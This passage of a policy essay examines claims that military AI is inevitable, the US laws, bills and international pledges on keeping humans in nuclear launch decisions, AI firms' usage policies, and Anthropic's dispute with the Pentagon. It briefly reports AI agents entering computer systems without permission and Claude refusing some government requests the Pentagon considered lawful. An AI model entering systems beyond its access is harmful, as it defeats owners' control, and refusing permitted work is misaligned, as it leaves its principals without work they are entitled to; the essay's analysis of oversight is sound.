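Officials are more open about wanting speed. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* criticises their habit of comparing AI to the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison implies a deadline, since the original project began as a race against Germany.

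Yet this argument rarely extends to launch authority. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a retired American nuclear planner writes that the United States must lead in AI and should not freeze development while China continues. The planner also wants an international ban on AI authorising a strategic attack by itself, and calls replacing the human decision "a surrender of sovereignty". Officials may be right that a rival's adoption of AI for decision support would put them at a disadvantage, so their urgency about that use has some basis.

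### Warning while building

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made this charge against companies that build AI while warning about it. In his June 2026 essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he accused them of solemnly describing the harm their products would do while acting helpless to prevent it. His main example was an Anthropic report that favoured slowing AI down if that were possible, but suggested that the company had to continue as long as less cautious developers did. Newport compared this to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but that automotive technology was too inevitable to slow down. In this example, the company uses inevitability mainly as an excuse for not stopping.

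Other critics extend the charge to researchers and campaigners. The AI Now Institute argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up development, because their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage a race with China. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that those who promote AI and those who fear it both overestimate what it can do. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage, which treats people in the industry as authorities and largely ignores the industry's critics.

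*AI Hype Goes Nucular*, a newsletter post, applies the charge to nuclear weapons, describing talk of nuclear chatbots as marketing that also makes other uses of chatbots seem modest. The marketing theory doesn't fit the Wired report on nuclear weapons and AI very well, since the report mainly featured nuclear specialists, not chatbot companies. But such talk can make other uses seem modest even if nobody planned it. Governments have publicly ruled out letting AI order a launch, while AI keeps spreading into work that their pledges don't clearly cover.

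Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject inevitability without basing their argument on accusations of bad faith. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) would make things much worse if the technology turns out to be ordinary. Chatbots spread through the Pentagon within months, but giving staff a chatbot takes much less time than reorganising their work around it.

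### Do the people who warn call it inevitable?

Some people who warn about AI come close to claiming that disaster is inevitable. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, said "We've run out of time" for adequate technical safeguards, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky predict disaster only if someone builds superintelligent AI, and they want governments to prevent that.

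In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also writes that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. It is consistent to treat the arrival as settled and the outcome as open. But his own company is working to bring about the arrival he treats as settled, so Newport's complaint about excuses applies more to him than to Soares.

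Warnings about AI in the military and infrastructure are often explicitly conditional. Marcus wrote in February 2026 that generative AI would probably soon make life-or-death decisions unless Anthropic successfully resisted the Pentagon's demands. A warning in The Washington Times (2025) about AI with the power to "darken cities or wage war" said that none of this was inevitable but that the window for restraint was narrowing.

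The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of AI and nuclear experts held with the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known groups warning of human extinction from AI. The experts saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command, so they can hardly have thought the outcome was inevitable.

People who dismiss superintelligence also predict that control will pass to AI. In *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart* (Random Length News, 2026), the media scholar Nolan Higdon calls AI "deeply stupid" and expects society to keep "handing the steering wheel" to it until governments regulate it properly.

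The prospect that action will become harder is a better reason for haste than inevitability. A rule that keeps chatbots out of missile-warning assessments causes little disruption while few officers rely on them, but much more once staff have forgotten how to work without them. People could still exaggerate how soon action will become harder, perhaps to win attention or donations. Listeners can test the claim by asking which decision is coming, who will make it and what would become harder afterwards.

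### What would prove intent?

A critic who says that someone claims inevitability in order to create urgency needs evidence of what that person believed. The tobacco industry left such evidence in a 1969 internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its line "doubt is our product" helped to show that the industry had deliberately spread uncertainty about smoking. Similar evidence about an AI company might be messages in which staff dismiss a forecast that the company then publishes, or a budget based on a slower timetable than the one it gives customers. Newport and the AI Now Institute rely mainly on incentives and public statements, which are much weaker evidence.

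Companies' conduct is hard to interpret. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns and that Anthropic acknowledged possible "catastrophic or existential risks" in a regulatory filing. Withholding a product costs money, so it looks sincere. But the Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* offers a self-interested motive, which is that companies don't want to release products that bring them a flood of lawsuits. The filing is weaker evidence of sincerity than the withheld model, because a company has legal reasons to list any risk that investors might later complain about.

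GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* describes both legitimate concern and financial self-interest. It suggests that alarming talk builds excitement before a company goes public, and that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres. Both explanations are plausible, but if racing ahead and slowing down are both treated as evidence of greed, nothing a company does could be evidence against it.

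Newport has moved towards thinking the companies are sincere. In June 2026 he told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that he didn't know which motive was mainly behind the warnings. In September, after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could kill everyone, he wrote *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, in which he guessed that the companies concentrated on especially risky AI agents because of a belief in salvation through technology. He also claimed that they could stop work on those agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, which would make greed a poor explanation for building them.

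In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he allowed that OpenAI's interest in selling shares might have played a part in one episode. But conversations with people connected to the companies had persuaded him that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. He still considers the harms "entirely avoidable". His charge is now recklessness more than deceit, so it no longer depends on showing that anyone is pretending.

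The charge holds up only as a claim about incentives and effects. It is strongest against companies, which profit when customers and investors think they have no choice. Officials seeking budgets have the same incentive, but some of their fears about rivals are justified. The charge mostly fails against people who warn about AI without selling it, because their demands make sense only if the outcome is still open.

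### Does a bad motive make a forecast false?

A bad motive can't make a forecast false, but it can make the forecaster's word worthless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain use of AI has a 30% chance of becoming standard within ten years. An independent expert predicts it 80% of the time when it is going to happen and 20% of the time when it isn't. Someone who hears the expert predict it should raise their estimate to:

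(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

Now suppose that a salesperson predicts it 95% of the time whether or not it is going to happen:

(0.95 × 0.3) ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 30%

The salesperson's prediction leaves the estimate at 30%. Lowering the estimate because a salesperson made the prediction would be a mistake. The listener should look for better evidence, such as contracts, budgets and test results.

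Critics of the warnings can have interests too. In the blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi, who takes extinction risk seriously, blames the backlash against such warnings mainly on a coordinated effort by "power and economic interests". Since each side can accuse the other of serving somebody's interests, examining motives is unlikely to show whether AI will enter a particular system.

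Claims of inevitability can also be meant to calm readers. The Hindustan Times column says that AI capabilities are "coming whether we like them or not", but concludes that companies should keep working so that people can understand these capabilities. It treats the recent alarm as a passing frenzy.

### A mistaken fear and a real bomb

A false forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as MacKenzie's history of missile accuracy suggests. Arrowsmith Press' *The Sky Did Not Burn* argues that today's talk about AI follows the same reasoning as the decision to build the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. He enlisted Albert Einstein to help persuade President Roosevelt, and their letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

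Szilard sincerely feared a German bomb, and his fear was reasonable given what he knew. But Germany never came close to building one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence of this, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all his colleagues continued the work that fear of Germany had started, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the following August.

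Even a sincere forecast can be self-fulfilling. The people who warned of a German atomic bomb were sincere, but their warning helped to create the weapon they feared. American officials could repeat the mistake if they automated part of their nuclear system because they assumed, without good evidence, that China was automating its own.

### Can a government simply decline?

A government can decline to give a language model launch authority, and an aviation authority can refuse to let one keep aircraft apart. Either handover would require a formal decision by identifiable people, so "we can simply decline" is a good answer to anyone who says it is inevitable.

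The charge that inevitability is claimed to create urgency is a weaker answer to warnings that AI is gaining access gradually. On a Lawfare podcast, a speaker who had interviewed several former heads of US Strategic Command said that all of them insisted on keeping a human in the loop. But the speaker thought this "isn't really the issue", because AI is entering the systems that surround the launch decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former officials, also covers AI "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning, despite an agreement between the United States and China that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons.

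Someone also has to be in a position to refuse. In September 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quoted Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who said that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command. Nobody ever decided that a chatbot should help direct the interception of a Chinese ship. Because nuclear command has so many separate systems, officials would also have to notice and judge a long series of purchases, software updates and borrowed summaries.

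Declining to install AI may also fail to keep it out, because in 2026 AI agents entered real computer systems without permission. Sceptics reply that human choices made this possible. The Korea Times blames flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that, in the best-known case, the developer had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

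The sceptics are probably right about the cause, but the developer made the choices they describe. The owners of those systems had never agreed to let the agents in, so a policy of refusing agents would not have protected the owners.

The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* argues that most critical infrastructure is safe from such attacks because it has no physical connection to the internet. Separation makes an intrusion much harder, but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Separation is also less practical for a planning tool like SMART, which needs outside data to work. A government that declines to use AI in these systems therefore still has to control what connects to them, trace where their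 information comes from and watch for intruders.

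## Which laws and pledges keep AI from the decision to launch?

No treaty forbids a state from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in that decision, and in early December 2026 the US Congress was negotiating a defence bill that might turn the American promise into a legal ban. The promises are fairly clear about the final order but much vaguer about the information and advice that come before it, where governments are most likely to use AI.

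A hypothetical case makes the wordings easier to compare. Staff give an LLM the latest intelligence and a library of strike plans that officers approved long ago. The model picks three plans and writes a page on each. A general reads the pages, finds nothing wrong and briefs the president, who chooses one. The model has no launch authority and a person approved its work, but it chose which options the president sees.

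### American policy and law

The American rule about a human in the loop comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It applies to actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it covers ending a nuclear war as well as starting one. It binds the military only until a president replaces it, which doesn't require asking Congress. Drafting the president's options is surely critical to informing the decision, so the rule requires a human in the loop for that too, but a general who reads a language model's draft seems to satisfy it.

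Congress put a related principle into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. A statute lasts longer than a posture review, but this one only states policy and sets no penalty. Its requirement for human action applies to carrying out a decision and does not cover advice beforehand, such as options drafted by a model.

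Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed an earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, in 2023, but Congress never passed it. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". Officials who knowingly violate a congressional spending ban can face prosecution, which is a stronger deterrent than the consequences of breaching a policy. But the bill would not have covered an LLM that writes briefing pages, because such a model is not a weapons system.

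### A ban on choosing targets

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider ban in June 2026. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon, or to launch or detonate one.

The bill's wording on targets might cover the invented case. Every strike plan has its own targets, so a model that picks three plans from a library is arguably selecting targets. The Department's lawyers could reply that planners chose the targets years earlier and that the president makes the real selection. They could also cite another section of the bill, which allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and similar work as long as it doesn't replace accountable human judgement. Courts often let a specific prohibition override a general permission, which would favour the stricter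 reading, but the bill doesn't settle the matter.

Even on the looser reading, the model would need special approval, because the bill treats AI that supports lethal targeting decisions as "high-consequence". A senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to confirm in writing that the Department had tested the model realistically, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failure modes and arranged a fallback. The Department would also have to notify Congress's armed services committees 15 days before first using such a system or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards.

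The bill also sets unusually practical requirements for the people in charge. They would need training in how the system fails, a way to raise doubts about odd results, and the "practical ability" to override the system or switch it off. These requirements are close to the conditions that make human approval a real safeguard. The people in charge would also need enough information to understand the basis for important recommendations, but only as far as is technically feasible. For an LLM, that exception could cancel this requirement, since nobody can fully trace why a model wrote a particular sentence.

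The bill binds only the Defense Department, so the CIA could go on using simulated foreign leaders to prepare a president's briefing. It's also unclear whether a model that only summarised early-warning reports would need the special approval. The bill's definition of high-consequence AI mentions nuclear command, but its list of mandatory categories mentions only nuclear targeting and launch. A later section prohibits both of those uses outright, but a future defence secretary might argue that Congress would not have required approval for something it meant to ban completely.

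The ban may also be too broad. Gillibrand's bill borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. Read literally, that definition could include older software that matches weapons to targets using the damage formula, even though engineers can check every step. Planners would have good reason to object, because they usually have time to review the results. A definition limited to language models would avoid this but would not cover other kinds of machine learning that are just as hard to inspect.

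### The defence bill in December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a narrower ban for its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but omits Gillibrand's ban on targeting. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin was among those who offered separate proposals on military AI and autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed–Coons language, so a ban on launch decisions by AI seems to have support in both parties.

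This wording would probably permit the model that drafts options, because the president still makes the decision. The committee left out targeting even though a colleague had just proposed banning AI from it. That makes it hard to defend a broader reading, in which a draft that shapes a decision counts as a use of AI "for" that decision.

The committee attached the ban to a larger set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators must be able to supervise these systems, interrupt them and return to manual control, and the systems must record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. These reports could have alerted other commands to the false report about the Chinese ship, but the rules may not cover chatbots used for intelligence. The office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of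 two-thirds, and the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

None of this was law in early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a vote to open debate on the Senate's version of the defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. By mid-November the full Senate had not returned to its bill, and staff from the two armed services committees were working out a compromise. As examples of unresolved differences, the firm lists a new command for robotic systems and limits on share buybacks by defence contractors. It doesn't list the nuclear clause, but that doesn't show that the House had agreed to it.

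On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a large package that could carry the defence bill along with government funding (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune thought the defence bill could pass if it was attached to other legislation. Some Democrats still wanted the defence bill to cut off money for the war with Iran. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions of the defence bill expire and the new Congress starts again. The next bill might still include the nuclear ban, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee that would write it.

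An enacted ban would still depend on Congress to enforce it. Few outsiders would learn of a breach in a secret system, and a citizen who did would struggle to show that it harmed them personally, which American courts require before they hear a case. Congress can hold hearings and withhold money, but a president might answer that the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief and leaves him free to take advice however he likes. That argument would be stronger against a ban on using AI to draft options than against a ban on letting it decide whether to launch.

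### Promises between governments

In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The wording closely follows the American posture review, but "control" is stronger than "in the loop". A general who approves three pages without seeing the plans the model rejected is in the loop, but it's debatable whether he controls what the president learns. In its defence AI strategy of the same year, Britain also promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, which mainly concerns who gives the order.

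A public promise can occasionally bind a state legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had shown an intention to be bound. The 2022 paper reads more like a description of good practice than a binding promise. The court also needs a state's consent before it can hear a case. France and the United States have withdrawn their general consent, and Britain's excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear states that the NPT recognises have consented too.

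The United States briefly tried to get more governments to adopt the promise. The first version of its political declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, contained almost the same nuclear clause, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out. The United States kept the policy for itself. The removal suggests that even a voluntary text was easier to agree on without the nuclear clause.

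China made its first such commitment jointly with the United States in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the commitment in its own account, so neither can easily deny it. The commitment does not define its terms or set out a follow-up procedure. It also does not mention early warning or advice, so it would allow an LLM to draft every option as long as a human picked one.

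The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025, which covers the risks of AI in nuclear command systems as well as in the final decision. It calls for human control and oversight of command systems that include AI, so a state could use a language model for drafting and still comply if humans oversaw it. Roughly 115 states supported the resolution, fewer than ten opposed it and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States already claims to follow much the same principle. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even the states that voted in favour took on no legal duty.

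The NPT binds its members, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and its 1968 text doesn't mention AI. Another review conference in spring 2026 left that text unchanged. These conferences work by consensus, so a single government can block a final document, as Russia did in 2022. Even an agreed document would be a political commitment rather than a legal one.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

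The newest promise is the broadest and the least well documented. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

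VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said but doesn't confirm it, because it is a proposal about AI in general rather than an agreement about military decisions.

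If Bessent's account is accurate, the new agreement is much broader than the one Biden and Xi made, since it extends to conventional war. But its wording is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer can only veto a machine's action. Nobody has defined a "major" military action either. The Lima statement therefore remains the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons, and Bessent said nothing to withdraw it.

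Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting the same day. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), their joint declaration reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command, and it would include Russia, which joined neither the 2022 promise nor the Lima statement.

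Some specialists want such talks to become more concrete. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published alongside news of consultations among the nuclear-weapon states, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human authority over launches into operational safeguards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thought researchers had produced too few detailed scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide what to restrict.

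### Would any of these texts forbid the drafting model?

| Text | What it asks for | Force in early December 2026 | The model that drafts options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for informing and executing | Policy, which a president can replace | Allowed if a person approves the draft |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise safeguards | Law, but only a statement of policy | Allowed |
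| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | No money for autonomous weapons that launch or choose targets without human control | Never passed | Allowed |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | No AI for choosing nuclear targets or carrying out a launch | Proposal | Possibly forbidden |
| Senate committee's text, 2026 | No AI for the decision to launch | Under negotiation | Probably allowed |
| British, French and US promise, 2022 | Human control of informing and executing | Political promise | Allowed if people control what it presents |
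| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control of the decision | Political promise | Allowed |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight of command systems with AI | Recommendation | Allowed with oversight |
| Trump–Xi agreement, 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Spoken, reported by a US official | Allowed |

Only Gillibrand's bill might forbid the model, and only because of its wording on targets. If the model summarised the adversary's intentions and left the choice of plans to an officer, even her bill would probably permit it, although a misleading summary could influence the president just as much.

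The posture review and the joint promise of 2022 have one advantage over the later statements because they include the word "informing". A strict official could use it to demand that staff show the president which plans the model had left out, or prepare the options once without the model. But neither text requires this, and an official who wanted faster briefings could read it as requiring only a signature.

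### Why states resist a binding text

Governments that affirm human control won't sign a treaty that requires it, partly because they want to use AI for much of the work that leads up to a decision. A binding text would have to define "control" and "critical", and any useful definition would restrict some tool that a military already has or hopes to buy. Vague wording lets every government endorse the principle while continuing its own programme. As in the earlier payoff tables, a state gives up little by promising to keep humans in charge of launch, but has more reason to fear falling behind a rival if it limits decision support.

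Trump has been open about this fear. He told CBS News in November that he didn't "mind guardrails" but didn't want the United States to end up in second place (AFP, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). He also claimed that China has no guardrails, although AFP points out that Beijing has complex rules on AI. At the Shenzhen summit, he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Bessent argued that the military agreement with Xi had nothing to do with competition, a claim that is easier to defend for the launch decision than for the software that prepares it.

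China is wary of anything that resembles arms control. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing cites this gap in rejecting three-way talks on reducing arsenals. The argument has less force against a rule on AI, which would not cap anyone's warheads. But Chinese officials might worry that talks on command systems would lead to questions about how many weapons those systems control and where the weapons are.

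Secrecy is an obstacle to a treaty for every nuclear-armed state. A government would have to reveal part of its command system to prove compliance, which could help an adversary plan an attack. Some states may also benefit from keeping rivals unsure about their systems. A rival that doesn't know how far Russia has automated Perimeter has an extra reason not to strike Moscow, and a treaty limiting such systems would remove some of that uncertainty.

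Nuclear-armed states may also object to who writes the rules. Most members of the General Assembly have no nuclear weapons, and many want to abolish them. A government that accepted a binding UN rule on its command system might expect demands about alert levels and targeting to follow. A more technical objection is that texts about the risks of AI can leave out its benefits, such as software that catches a false alarm. That is a reasonable argument for careful drafting, but not against banning AI from the launch decision itself, since such a ban would not affect warning software.

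Supporters of a treaty can reply that voluntary promises are least reliable when a state most wants to break them. A sentence in a meeting summary would hardly stop leaders from automating retaliation if they feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond. A treaty might not stop them either. The NPT allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

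Promises without enforcement can help by changing what rivals expect. In the earlier example, where each state does best by matching the other, a believable promise that lowered the estimated chance of the rival automating from 60% to 40% would make keeping humans in the decision the better choice again. A statement that both governments publish in matching words is much more useful for this than one official's recollection on television.

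## Can AI companies refuse such uses?

An AI company can refuse to supply a language model for nuclear command or air-traffic control, but the customer can usually get a similar model elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two military uses and reached an agreement with OpenAI almost immediately. Refusal is most likely to work before anyone depends on the model, and where a regulator can't approve the system without the maker's help.

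### What the usage policies restrict

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a company's models. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the 2026 policy of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| Company | Weapons | Infrastructure and safety-critical control | Exceptions |
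|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "targeting, fire control, or engagement"; no operating nuclear weapons or planning their deployment | No disrupting infrastructure; a person must be able to stop hardware that the model controls | Tailored government contracts |
| OpenAI | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Case by case |
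| Google | No specific clause | No disrupting infrastructure; human supervision of some automated decisions | Where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm |
| xAI | No developing "weapons of mass destruction" | No "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's safety | Written consent to bypass safeguards |
| Meta | No "warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | No "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" | Case by case |

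None of the five policies names nuclear command or air-traffic control, so whether they cover these uses depends largely on interpretation. Meta's wording plainly covers a model that drafts a president's strike options. Anthropic's ban on planning the deployment of nuclear weapons and OpenAI's ban on weapons "use" probably cover it too. xAI's weapons clause mentions only development, and Google's policy has no such clause. If the model only summarised intelligence, Anthropic's weapons clause might not apply, but OpenAI would still have to approve the work because it now requires approval for every national-security use.

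Anthropic's rules don't fit air-traffic control well. They apply to aircraft when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval. An LLM that gave headings by radio might fall outside them, because a pilot decides whether to turn. If its commands went straight to an autopilot, a qualified person would have to be able to stop the equipment or put it in a safe state. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and holding its course isn't safe if another aircraft is converging with it. An earlier version of the rules named "air traffic control systems", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), but only to bar users from disrupting them.

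Google's business terms may be stricter than its general policy. Google Cloud forbids customers to use its services for "High Risk Activities". Google's *Acceptable Use Policy* for an older product gives "nuclear facilities, air traffic control, or life support systems" as examples. If the cloud terms mean the same, Google has the clearest ban on use in air-traffic control of any of these companies, though "nuclear facilities" suggests power stations more than command posts. Software licences have carried similar clauses since the 1990s, mainly to protect the seller from lawsuits.

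Government customers can often negotiate different terms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but keeps the ban on designing or using weapons. Anthropic considers, among other things, whether the model suits the task and how much democratic oversight the agency has. Meta also judges government requests individually. In late 2024 it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its standard policy bans military use.

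Companies can also rewrite their policies at will. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use, saying some national-security work fitted its mission, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Google later dropped a promise not to pursue AI for weapons, according to WebJosh's *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*. Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their rules.

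### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon when the dispute began, but it excluded two uses: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. Neither exclusion would have stopped an LLM from preparing options for a president, because a person would still choose among them.

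Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". His department also had practical complaints. PJ Media, a conservative site, reports from the court record that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept the two exclusions. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad then made officials more worried that Claude might fail when they needed it.

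*The Washington Post* reported in February that a Pentagon official had also raised a nuclear scenario in the talks, asking whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile flying towards the United States. The question concerned interception, not launching a nuclear weapon. A defence official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. No transcript is public, so Amodei's answer remains in dispute.

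On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Pentagon based the label on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the label in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. That statute defines a supply-chain risk mainly as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system. The second statute covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*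 (2026) reported.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

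In late September both rulings stood, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The Washington ruling did not bar other parts of the government from using Claude.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Pentagon) states that the military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier one. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

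Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract permits "all lawful purposes", and that its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit might shrink too. OpenAI's current limits would prohibit an LLM from ordering a nuclear launch by itself, but probably not from recommending one to a president.

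Less is publicly known about the other suppliers. Tech Trends, an anonymous blog, reports that xAI allowed the military "all lawful use" of its model Grok in classified systems.

The law places few limits on AI in nuclear command, so a contract that allows all lawful uses leaves most of the limits to military policy. If Congress banned AI from at least the launch decision, every such contract would no longer permit the banned uses.

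### Three ways to refuse

A supplier can refuse through its contract, through the model's training or by withholding the model altogether.

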